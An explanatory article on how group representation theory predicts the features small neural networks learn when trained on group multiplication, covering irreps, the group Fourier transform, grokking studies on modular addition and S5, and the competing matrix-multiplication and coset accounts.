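# Group representation theory as a predictor of the features neural networks learn on symmetric tasks

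## What are groups, representations and the multiplication task?

Group representation theory is the branch of algebra that studies groups, the mathematical form of symmetry, by turning their elements into matrices. Machine-learning researchers have recently begun using it as a guide to what a small neural network will look like inside once it has learned a symmetric task. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the outputs match a set of examples. The patterns that form in the weights are called features, and they are normally discovered only by inspecting the network after training. The open question is whether researchers can predict these features before training, from the symmetry of the task alone.

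In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether a network that learns to multiply the elements of a finite group discovers the group's irreducible representations. Group multiplication is a good test case because the task is a finite table and old theorems determine the candidate features, leaving nothing to tune.

### Groups and their multiplication tables

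A group G is a set with a rule that combines any two elements a and b into an element of the set, usually written ab. The rule must be associative, so that (ab)c = a(bc). The set must contain an identity element e, with ae = ea = a, and every element a must have an inverse a⁻¹, with aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e. The order of the group, |G|, is the number of elements in it.

The most familiar group is addition modulo n, called the cyclic group Zₙ. Its elements are 0, 1, ..., n − 1, and the "product" of two elements is the remainder when their sum is divided by n. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Zₙ is abelian, meaning that the order of the two elements does not affect their product.

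S3, the group of all six rearrangements of three objects, is the smallest group that is not abelian. In the usual notation, (1 2) swaps objects 1 and 2, and (1 2 3) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. A product ab means "do b, then a", so (1 2)(2 3) = (1 2 3) but (2 3)(1 2) = (1 3 2). S3 is also the group of symmetries of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners, where the three swaps are reflections, and (1 2 3) and (1 3 2) are rotations by a third of a turn.

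A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the rotations {e, (1 2 3), (1 3 2)} or the pair {e, (1 2)}. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset. The cosets of a subgroup divide the group into parts of equal size. The subgroup of rotations has two cosets, the rotations themselves and the set of three swaps.

Two elements g and g′ are conjugate if g′ = hgh⁻¹ for some h, which roughly means they are the same move after relabelling the objects. A conjugacy class consists of all the elements conjugate to a given element. S3 has three classes: the identity alone, the three swaps, and the two rotations. In an abelian group, hgh⁻¹ = g, so every element is in a class by itself.

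The group composition task is to predict ab from a and b. For Zₙ this is modular addition. For S3 the whole task fits in one table, with a down the side and b along the top:

| a \ b | e | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | e | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) |
| (1 2) | (1 2) | e | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) |
| (2 3) | (2 3) | (1 3 2) | e | (1 2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2) |
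| (1 3) | (1 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) | e | (1 2) | (2 3) |
| (1 2 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3 2) | e |
| (1 3 2) | (1 3 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2) | e | (1 2 3) |

The symmetry of the task is a property of this table. Replacing a with ga throughout changes every answer from ab to g(ab), and replacing b with bh changes every answer from ab to (ab)h. Relabeling the inputs and outputs together in this way therefore leaves the table unchanged.

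### The network

Most of the theory concerns a very small network with one hidden layer. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, set it up as follows. Each input is one-hot: the element a enters as a list of |G| numbers, all zero except for a 1 in the place that belongs to a. A neuron has three weight vectors u, v and w, each with |G| entries. Because of the one-hot code, the first input simply picks out the entry u_a and the second picks out v_b. The neuron adds the two, squares the sum and multiplies the result into w:

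output of one neuron = (u_a + v_b)² w

This is again a list of |G| numbers, one for each possible answer c. The network sums these lists over all its neurons. Entry c of the total is the score for answer c, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. He and colleagues use the same network with a separate scale factor for each neuron. They chose the square because it keeps the algebra tractable, and they give the two inputs separate weights u and v because the left and right factors play different roles when ab ≠ ba.

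Expanding the square gives u_a² + 2u_a v_b + v_b². The first and last terms each depend on only one input, so any information about how a and b combine must come from the middle term. The useful part of a neuron's contribution to the score of c is therefore 2u_a v_b w_c, a product in which u_a depends only on a, v_b only on b and w_c only on c.

The network's design depends only on the number of elements in the group. S3 and Z₆ both have six elements, so their networks have the same inputs, outputs and number of weights. The one-hot code doesn't encode which elements are near each other or which are inverses. The two networks differ only in the answers they are trained on, so any structure specific to S3 in the trained weights comes from training.

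Each weight vector is a function on the group, since u assigns one number u_a, also written u(a), to each element a. Predicting the features therefore means predicting which functions on G will appear as u, v and w. A function on G is a list of |G| numbers, so these functions form a |G|-dimensional space. The obvious basis for that space consists of spikes, functions that are 1 at one element and 0 elsewhere. Representation theory supplies another basis, built from the group's multiplication.

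### Representations and their irreducible parts

A representation of G is a map ρ that assigns to each element an invertible d × d matrix, in general with complex entries, in such a way that

ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b)

for all a and b. Multiplying matrices then mirrors multiplying group elements. The number d is the dimension. Every group has the trivial representation, which sends each element to the number 1. S3 also has the sign representation, which sends a permutation to +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number.

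A larger example is the permutation representation of S3, which sends each permutation to the 3 × 3 matrix that shuffles three coordinates in that way. *Fourier Theoretic Probabilistic Inference over Permutations* (Huang, Guestrin and Guibas, 2009) uses it to show how a representation splits into smaller ones. Shuffling coordinates leaves the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged. If one takes that direction as the first axis and two directions perpendicular to it as the others, all six matrices become block-diagonal, with a 1 × 1 block and a 2 × 2 block. The 1 × 1 block always equals 1, so it is the trivial representation, and the 2 × 2 block is a two-dimensional representation.

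An irreducible representation, or irrep, cannot be split into smaller representations, because the only subspaces that all its matrices map into themselves are zero and the whole space. Two representations that differ only by a change of basis are equivalent and count as one.

By Maschke's theorem, every representation of a finite group over the complex numbers is a direct sum of irreps. *Introduction to representation theory* (Etingof et al., 2009) proves this by averaging over the group. If W is a subspace that all the matrices preserve and P is any projection onto W, then the average of ρ(g)Pρ(g⁻¹) over all g is also a projection onto W, and it commutes with every ρ(g). The vectors it sends to zero therefore form a second preserved subspace, and the whole space is the direct sum of the two. Repeating this on each subspace until none can be split further leaves only irreps. A similar average,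 over inner products, shows that there is always a basis in which the matrices are unitary, meaning that the inverse of ρ(g) is its conjugate transpose. From here on, the matrices are assumed to be unitary.

The character of a representation is the trace of its matrices, χ(g) = tr ρ(g), where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A change of basis does not affect the trace, and for the same reason χ(hgh⁻¹) = χ(g), so the character is constant on each conjugacy class. The character determines the representation up to equivalence. Over the complex numbers, the number of irreps equals the number of conjugacy classes.

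The irreps also satisfy a counting rule. If their dimensions are d₁, d₂, ..., then

|G| = d₁² + d₂² + ...

For S3 this nearly does the whole job. Three classes mean three irreps, and the only way to write 6 as a sum of three nonzero squares is 1 + 1 + 4. The two one-dimensional irreps are the trivial and the sign representation. The two-dimensional one is the 2 × 2 block from above, and it moves the plane of the triangle by rotations and reflections. Its traces complete the character table:

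| Irrep of S3 | identity (1 element) | swaps (3 elements) | rotations (2 elements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| two-dimensional | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The rows are orthogonal when we weight each column by the size of its class. For the first and last rows, the sum is 1·2 + 3·0 + 2·(−1) = 0. A representation is irreducible exactly when the average square of its character over the group is 1, which gives a quick test. The permutation representation has character 3, 1, 0 (the number of objects that stay put), with average square (9 + 3 + 0)/6 = 2. It is therefore reducible and contains two different irreps, which agrees with the splitting by hand.

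### The group Fourier transform

Each entry of an irrep's matrices is itself a function on the group: fix the row i and column j, and let g vary. These functions are orthogonal. Averaged over the group, the product of ρᵢⱼ(g) with the complex conjugate of σₖₗ(g) is

- 1/d, if ρ and σ are the same irrep of dimension d and the positions (i, j) and (k, l) agree;
- 0 otherwise.

An irrep of dimension d has d² entries, and the counting rule puts the total over all irreps at |G|. Orthogonal functions are independent, so the matrix entries form a basis for all functions on the group. Here is that basis for S3, with M for the two-dimensional irrep in the real form that Huang and colleagues tabulate:

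| g | trivial | sign | M₁₁ | M₁₂ | M₂₁ | M₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1 2) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (2 3) | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | √3/2 | √3/2 | −1/2 |
| (1 3) | 1 | −1 | 1/2 | −√3/2 | −√3/2 | −1/2 |
| (1 2 3) | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −√3/2 | √3/2 | −1/2 |
| (1 3 2) | 1 | 1 | −1/2 | √3/2 | −√3/2 | −1/2 |

(He and colleagues print this irrep in another basis, with complex entries, and their matrices multiply correctly only if one reads products of permutations from left to right.)

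What sets this basis apart from the spikes is its behaviour under the symmetry of the task. Shift a matrix entry by a group element h, and the multiplication rule gives

ρᵢⱼ(hg) = Σₖ ρᵢₖ(h) ρₖⱼ(g)

Shifting a matrix entry of an irrep on the left or right gives a linear combination of entries of the same irrep. The entries of a d-dimensional irrep therefore span a d²-dimensional space of functions that every shift maps to itself. The shifts of a spike, a function that is nonzero at only one group element, include all |G| spikes, which together span the space of all functions on the group.

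The group Fourier transform measures how much of a function f lies in each block. In the normalisation of He and colleagues, the Fourier coefficient of f at ρ is the d × d matrix

f̂(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g) ρ(g⁻¹)

and the inversion formula rebuilds f from its coefficients:

f(g) = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr( f̂(ρ) ρ(g) )

The trace multiplies each entry of the coefficient matrix by the matching entry of ρ(g) and adds up the products, so the formula writes f in the basis of matrix entries. Orthogonality makes this work, because the transform of a single entry of ρ vanishes everywhere except at ρ. Other works place the constants elsewhere. Diaconis and Rockmore (1990), in *Efficient computation of the Fourier transform on finite groups*, define the transform as the sum of f(s)ρ(s) with no constant in front, which moves the factor 1/|G| into the inversion formula.

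Squared lengths also add up across blocks. The average of |f(g)|² over the group equals the sum over irreps of d_ρ times the sum of the squared entries of f̂(ρ), so we can measure the share of a weight vector's squared length that lies in a given irrep. Before training, the weights are random with no preferred direction, and the average share in an irrep of dimension d is d²/|G|. For example, the group S5 of permutations of five objects has 120 elements and irreps of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. A random weight vector there has on average about 13% of its squared length in each four-dimensional irrep, since 16/120 ≈ 0.13. A single-irrep neuron, one whose u, v and w all lie in one irrep (or in one irrep and its complex conjugate), has a share of 100%, which random weights will not produce by chance.

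### A weight vector on S3, worked through

Suppose a neuron has the input weights

u = (2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0)

on the elements e, (1 2), (2 3), (1 3), (1 2 3), (1 3 2), in that order. Up to a factor of six this is an example of Huang and colleagues, who use it as a probability distribution. The coefficient at the trivial irrep is the mean, 6/6 = 1. At the sign irrep it is (2 − 1 − 2 − 0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0. For the two-dimensional irrep, each swap is its own inverse and the inverse of (1 2 3) is (1 3 2), so the coefficient is

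û(M) = (1/6) · [ 2M(e) + M((1 2)) + 2M((2 3)) + M((1 3 2)) ]

The top row of û(M) is 1/4, √3/4 and the bottom row is √3/12, 1/4. (Huang and colleagues, whose convention transposes the matrix, print √3/4 for both off-diagonal entries; one should be √3/12.) The inversion formula, which recovers all six weights, becomes u(g) = 1 + 2 tr( û(M) M(g) ). At the identity the trace is 1/2, so the weight is 2. At (1 2) the trace is 0, which gives 1, and at (1 3) it is −1/2, which gives 0.

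Apart from the constant 1, then, this vector lies entirely in the two-dimensional irrep. Its coefficient matrix is the product of a single column, (1/4, √3/12), and a single row, (1, √3), which makes it a rank-one coefficient. Geometrically, the column is an arrow in the plane pointing at 30°, and the row gives a fixed direction at 60°. The symmetry M(g) of the triangle moves the arrow, and the weight at g depends on how far the moved arrow reaches along the fixed direction. The rotation (1 2 3) carries the arrow to 150°, at right angles to that direction, so the weight there is just the constant 1. In an irrep of dimension d, a rank-one coefficient has only 2d − 1 free numbers, compared with d² for a general coefficient.

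A spike at the identity is a useful contrast. Its coefficients are 1/6, 1/6 and one sixth of the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so it has a part in every irrep, and the matrix has rank two. The inversion formula for the spike also says something about the task itself. The right answer to "a times b" is the c for which abc⁻¹ = e, so the table of correct answers is a spike in abc⁻¹:

(1 if c = ab, otherwise 0) = (1/|G|) Σ_ρ d_ρ χ_ρ(abc⁻¹)

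The character χ_ρ(abc⁻¹) is the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), which expands into a sum of d³ terms. Each term multiplies one entry of ρ(a), one of ρ(b) and one of ρ(c⁻¹), so it has the form the network produces, u(a)v(b)w(c). Two neurons produce one such product exactly, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. For S3, one can leave out the trivial irrep because it raises all scores equally, and 2·(1 + 8) = 18 single-irrep neurons then solve the task perfectly.

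A network can solve the task with irreps, but it doesn't need them. For example, we can give each of the 36 pairs (a, b) its own two neurons, with spikes at a in u, b in v and ab in w. This makes a lookup table with 72 neurons and perfect accuracy. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues likewise construct a network that fits every example although its weights are not concentrated on any frequency. So if trained networks have single-irrep neurons, something about the training, or about what counts as a good solution, must favour them.

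### Cyclic groups: sines and cosines

For an abelian group all the matrices ρ(g) commute. Commuting unitary matrices share their eigenvectors, and the line through a shared eigenvector is a preserved subspace, so every irrep is one-dimensional. Zₙ has n conjugacy classes and therefore n irreps, which are

ρₖ(m) = e^(2πikm/n), for k = 0, 1, ..., n − 1

The number k is the frequency. The Fourier coefficient at ρₖ is a single complex number, the average of f(m)e^(−2πikm/n) over m, so the group Fourier transform is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform.

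When f is real, its Fourier expansion can be written in sines and cosines. The complex conjugate of ρₖ is ρₙ₋ₖ, and the coefficients at k and n − k are also conjugates of each other, so the two terms add up to a single wave, 2|f̂(ρₖ)| cos(2πkm/n + φ), where φ is the phase of the coefficient. When n is odd, every real weight vector on Zₙ is a constant plus (n − 1)/2 such waves. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*, an informal account by He, Wang and colleagues (2026) of their results, explains that a network trained on modular addition has cosines in its weights because they are the irreps of the cyclic group in real form.

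It is instructive to run the weights (2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0) through this recipe as well, now as a function on Z₆ with the elements 0 to 5 in order. The result is

f(m) = 1 + (2/3) cos(πm/3 − π/3) + (2/3)(−1)^m

The last term is the frequency k = 3, which is its own conjugate and alternates between +1 and −1. The vector that lay in a single non-trivial irrep of S₃ is therefore a mixture of two frequencies on Z₆. Whether a list of six weights is a pure feature depends on the group, so predictions from symmetry would have to differ for two networks that are identical before training.

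On Z₆, the irrep at each frequency is either already real or can be paired with its conjugate to form a real representation. Some other groups also have irreps that are equivalent to their conjugates but cannot be written with real matrices, so relating complex irreps to a network's real weights is not always this simple.

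## What features did researchers find in trained networks?

Researchers first found irreps by analyzing the weights of trained networks, and only later tried to explain why networks learn them.

The first hint came from Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, who trained small transformers to fill in missing entries of tables like the one for S3. A transformer is a network that reads a sequence of symbols and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions. Like one-hot inputs, the symbols carried no information about the elements they stood for. On division modulo 97, with half the table as training data, the network got almost every training entry right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the other half. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

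Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of some trained networks in two dimensions. For modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle. For S5, the permutations formed clusters, each of which was a coset of a ten-element subgroup or of one of its conjugates. The researchers presented the plots as qualitative and did not work out what the networks were calculating.

### Sines and cosines in modular addition

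Nanda and Lieberum posted an analysis of such networks, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, in August 2022. Nanda, Chan and colleagues followed with a full account in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

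The first layer of this network is an embedding, a table of 128 numbers for each of the 113 inputs. Each of the 128 columns is a function on Z₁₁₃, like the weight vectors u and v, so it has a Fourier transform. Of the 56 nonzero frequencies, only six had sizable components in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle. For a frequency k, write ω = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus. The embedding supplies the sines and cosines of ωa and ωb. The middle of the network multiplies them to get

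cos ω(a+b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

sin ω(a+b) = sin ωa cos ωb + cos ωa sin ωb

and the output weights, which contain cos ωc and sin ωc, turn these into a score for each possible answer c:

cos ω(a+b−c) = cos ω(a+b) cos ωc + sin ω(a+b) sin ωc

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means k(a+b−c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, this happens only when c is the correct sum.

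Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 1. The scores are:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| sum | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer scores highest, but by only 0.38. With both, the margin rises to 1.60, because the wrong answers that score well at one frequency score badly at the other. Adding k = 3 would give every wrong answer a score of −0.5 and the right answer a score of 3.

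With p = 113 a single frequency is much less decisive, since its best wrong answer scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998. At frequency 14 the culprits are the answers that are off by 8. Frequency 35 gives those answers −0.990. Answers off by 16 do well at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but frequency 52 gives them about −0.65. (Nanda and colleagues print −0.56.)

Nanda and colleagues found that a weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in all the trained network's scores. For 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the neuron's variance. These 433 are single-irrep neurons to a good approximation.

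Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on these frequencies by deleting parts of its scores and measuring the loss, the average of −log(probability given to the right answer). Deleting any one of the key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. In four further runs, deleting all the key frequencies together raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.7 from uniform guessing.

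The features also formed before the network generalised. Nanda and colleagues found that the periodic solution developed between roughly epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy then jumped as weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

### From frequencies to matrices

Sines and cosines suit modular addition, but S5 has no obvious frequencies. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the waves were a special case and that networks use irreps for every finite group. (They credit a conversation at a party with Joe Benton and Sam Marks, who had seen the connection between S5 and representation theory.) Their algorithm, "group composition via representations", has three steps:

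1. Map a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) of an irrep.
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Score each answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ_ρ(abc⁻¹).

The last step is easy for a network because the trace is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), and the output layer can store the weights, which are entries of ρ(c⁻¹). Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

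The score peaks at c = ab because the trace of ρ(g) has its largest real part when ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Repeating any element g of a finite group enough times gives the identity, so some power of ρ(g) is the identity matrix. Every eigenvalue of ρ(g) is therefore a root of unity, a complex number of size 1. The trace is the sum of d eigenvalues, so its real part is at most d, and it reaches d only if all of them equal 1, which makes ρ(g) the identity matrix. When c = ab, the element g = abc⁻¹ is the identity, so the correct answer always gets the top score. No other answer ties with it if ρ is faithful, meaning that only the identity element maps to the identity matrix.

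S5 shows why a network might benefit from using more than one irrep. Its "standard" irrep has dimension 4 and comes from shuffling five coordinates, just as the two-dimensional irrep of S3 comes from shuffling three. Its character is the number of objects a permutation leaves in place, minus 1. The correct answer therefore scores 4, the ten answers that differ from it by one swap score 2, and all others score 1 or less. The sign irrep is not faithful and cannot solve the task alone, since it gives the correct answer and 59 wrong ones the same score. But adding its character to the standard one lowers the scores of the ten runners-up. The correct answer then scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2, so the gap grows from 2 to 3.

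For cyclic groups, Chughtai and colleagues used irreps over the real numbers. These are the trivial representation, the sign representation when n is even, and, for each k between 0 and n/2, the rotation

| | |
|---|---|
| cos(2πkx/n) | −sin(2πkx/n) |
| sin(2πkx/n) | cos(2πkx/n) |

No line through the origin of the real plane maps to itself under every rotation, so this representation is irreducible over the reals. Over the complex numbers it splits into the conjugate pair with frequencies k and n − k. Its character is 2 cos(2πkx/n), which for x = a + b − c is twice the score that Nanda and colleagues found. Each rotation representation accounts for two dimensions of the space of functions, not the four that the counting rule from the complex theory would give, because its four matrix entries contain only two different functions up to sign.

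### The evidence from S5

Chughtai and colleagues most closely studied a network with two embeddings, a hidden layer of 128 neurons and an output layer. The embeddings feed linearly into the hidden layer, so each neuron contributes ReLU(u_a + v_b) w, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This network is the same as the one in the theory, except that it uses ReLU instead of squaring. They trained it on 40% of the S5 table for 250,000 epochs.

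The researchers first measured how much of each set of weights lies in each irrep. In both embeddings, 93.0% was in the standard irrep and 6.95% in the sign irrep, with nothing measurable elsewhere. Random weights would have about 13% in the standard irrep and 1% in the sign irrep. The output weights had 84.5% in the standard irrep and 9.6% in the sign irrep. The neurons also divided cleanly, with 119 using the standard irrep, 7 using the sign irrep, and 2 never switching on.

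Chughtai and colleagues arranged all 120³ scores as a vector and, for each irrep ρ, measured its cosine similarity with the vector of values χ_ρ(abc⁻¹). The similarity was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Because different characters are orthogonal, the squares of these similarities can be added, and the two characters together explain 84.8% of the variance.

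Deletion tests on the same network gave these losses:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| keep only the two characters in the scores | 70% lower |
| remove the sign character from the scores | 0.0006 |
| remove the standard character from the scores | 7.23 |
| remove both | 7.60 |
| remove the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts of the neurons' outputs | no change |
| remove the standard ρ(ab) part of the neurons' outputs | 7.55 |

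Uniform guessing would give a loss of 4.79. The network needs the standard irrep, while the sign irrep makes only a small difference, which is consistent with the score gaps above.

For the sign irrep, one can read off how the network multiplies. Write s and t for the signs of a and b. The sign neurons compute ReLU of s + t, −s − t, s − t and −s + t. The first two add up to |s + t| and the last two to |s − t|, and

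|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st

whenever s and t are +1 or −1. The output weights supply the minus sign. (Chughtai and colleagues print the sum of all four terms, which would be constant.)

The neurons for the standard irrep are harder to interpret. Functions of ab in this irrep account for only 11.3% of their variance, against 39.6% for functions of a alone and 37.1% for functions of b alone. Another 12.1% fits none of the three. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸, but they did so by taking the part of the activations that already lies in the span of the entries of ρ(ab) and changing its basis. This shows that the output layer has access to all sixteen entries, but not how 119 ReLU neurons produce them. Chughtai and colleagues could only suggest that the method resembles the one for signs.

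### Seven groups and two designs

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the measurements on seven groups: two cyclic groups, the symmetry groups of regular polygons with 59 and 61 corners (D59 and D61), S5, S6, and the group of even permutations of five objects (A5). For each group, they trained four networks of the design above and four transformers. They identified each network's "key" irreps, those whose characters appeared in its scores, and measured how much of everything else these irreps explained. The table below gives the averages for the first design. Its last column is averaged from their results for single runs.

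| Group | Elements | Left embedding | Output weights | Neuron activations | Part of these from ρ(ab) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁₁₃ | 113 | 99.5% | 98.1% | 90.3% | 12.0% | 95.6% |
| Z₁₁₈ | 118 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 97.6% |
| D59 | 118 | 99.7% | 98.5% | 87.7% | 12.4% | 53.4% |
| D61 | 122 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 87.6% | 12.5% | 52.5% |
| S5 | 120 | 100.0% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 12.1% | 60.8% |
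| S6 | 720 | 99.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% | 9.0% | 49.1% |
| A5 | 60 | 99.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Results for the transformers were similar, with 94% to 99.9% of the embedding in the key irreps. In the first design, deleting the ρ(ab) terms of the key irreps from the neurons raised the average loss on the training data to between 6 and 12, depending on the group. Keeping only those terms left the average loss on unseen pairs below 0.01.

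The embedding figures are all high, but how informative they are depends on how much of the space the key irreps cover, which varies from run to run. One of the A5 networks used all four non-trivial irreps, of dimensions 3, 3, 4 and 5. Together these span 59 of the 60 dimensions, so even random weights would have about 98% of their squared length in that span. The networks for Z₁₁₃ used 10 to 15 frequencies, which cover only 18% to 27% of the space, so a figure of 99.5% is much more informative for them. In the main S5 network, the sorting of individual neurons is stronger evidence than any of these totals.

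In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) compute candidate subspaces for the embedding from the group's multiplication table before training. For S5 they find two candidates, each a single irrep with 16 of the 120 dimensions. Across twenty ordinary training runs, a median of 90.5% of the embedding's squared length ended up in one of these subspaces, compared with 13.3% expected by chance. Eight of the runs ended with only 33% to 58% but still generalised fully.

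The 2023 evidence is weakest in the last column of the table. The characters explain nearly all of the scores for cyclic groups, but only about half for the other groups. The main S5 network, at 84.8%, was unusually good, and the four S5 networks in the comparison ranged from 39% to 85%. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the gap to the ReLU, which can only approximate a matrix product and leaves other terms behind. They don't count this as evidence against their algorithm, because deleting the unexplained part of the scores did no harm in the main network. That result is fair support for the claim that the network relies on the characters to get its answers, but weaker support for the claim that it computes them by multiplying matrices.

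The choice of groups also limits what one can conclude about representations that are not real. The irreps of D59, D61, S5, S6 and A5 can all be written with real matrices, and the non-real irreps of the cyclic groups are one-dimensional and come in conjugate pairs. None of the seven groups has a complex-type irrep of dimension two or more, or an irrep of quaternionic type.

### Features and algorithm are separate claims

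These early papers made two claims without distinguishing them. Both appear in one sentence of the abstract of *Neural Networks Learn Representation Theory*, an earlier version of the work by Chughtai and colleagues. The claim that networks learn several irreps is about where the weights lie, while the claim that they convert group composition into matrix multiplication is about what the network computes with those weights.

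The first claim can be true without the second. For example, take the function on S5 that equals 4 if a permutation leaves object 1 in place and −1 otherwise. This function lies entirely in the standard irrep, so a neuron with these input weights would count as evidence for the first claim. But the function depends only on whether object 1 moved, which can be described without a 4 × 4 matrix.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, accept Chughtai and colleagues' claim that the weights concentrate on particular irreps, which they call "irrep sparsity". They object that Chughtai and colleagues left the ReLU step as a black box and so did not fully explain the algorithm. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, had already proposed a different algorithm, based on cosets. They trained the same design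 on S5 and S6 and also found weights concentrated on particular irreps, but they found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the one-dimensional sign irrep. In their view, the deletion tests and the match with the characters fit the coset algorithm just as well.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms, even for modular addition. The claim that each neuron specialises in a single irreducible representation (irrep) has held up better, and theorists set out to derive it. Morwani and colleagues derived single-irrep neurons from margin maximisation, and He and colleagues proved that an idealised form of gradient training drives each neuron towards a single irrep.

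## Do these features show which algorithm the network runs?

The two main accounts of what a network does with its single-irrep neurons are the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues proposed and the coset algorithm of Stander and colleagues.

### An algorithm built from cosets

On the coset account, each neuron helps determine whether the product ab has some property, such as sending object 5 to object 1. Since ab means "do b, then a", this happens exactly when b sends 5 to the same object that a sends to 1. The neuron therefore needs only the object b sends 5 to and the object a sends to 1. Each of these corresponds to a coset, because the permutations that send 5 to a given object form a coset of the subgroup that leaves 5 in place, and those that send a given object to 1 form a coset of the subgroup that leaves 1 in place.

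Stander and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron whose weights take the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The table gives the sum u_a + v_b before the ReLU acts on it:

| | b sends 5 to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 | to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sends 1 to 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| a sends 2 to 1 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| a sends 3 to 1 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| a sends 4 to 1 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
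| a sends 5 to 1 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The sum is zero only on the diagonal, where ab sends 5 to 1. The ReLU passes only positive sums, so the neuron is active in the ten cells above the diagonal, and any activity means that ab does not send 5 to 1. A second neuron with all signs reversed is active in the ten cells below. When either neuron is active, the output weights lower the scores of permutations that send 5 to 1, relative to the rest. Whether ab sends 5 to 1 is one of 25 such questions for S5, and together their answers determine ab.

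The researchers came to this idea by plotting the inputs to single neurons. One neuron's values were nearly constant on each coset of a 20-element subgroup of S5. To check the others, they defined

C_H(f) = (sum of the variances of f within each coset of H) / (variance of f)

which is zero when f is constant on every coset. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 subgroups of S6 for the one that gave each neuron its lowest value. In 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, over 99% of neurons had a value below 1, and the vast majority were below 10⁻⁶. Deleting the neurons at or above 1 left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two fell only to 99% and 98%.

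The discovery of neurons that take only five different values adds to the 2023 findings. A typical function in the standard irrep of S5 takes 120, and the matrix-multiplication algorithm gives no reason to expect so few.

### Why the characters fit both accounts

The match between scores and characters was a main piece of evidence for matrix multiplication, but counting cosets also produces it. Suppose a network gives each answer c one point for every object that c and ab send to the same place. The total is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which equals the character of the standard irrep plus 1, and the network can compute it without forming a 4 × 4 matrix. Stander and colleagues show that a similar correlation holds for other families of conjugate subgroups if their coset functions involve only one non-trivial irrep.

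They also looked for evidence that would favour cosets. Neurons assigned to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons from the same family of conjugate subgroups, the average was about zero. These neurons often share an irrep, so one might expect their weights to be somewhat similar if the irrep were the unit that mattered.

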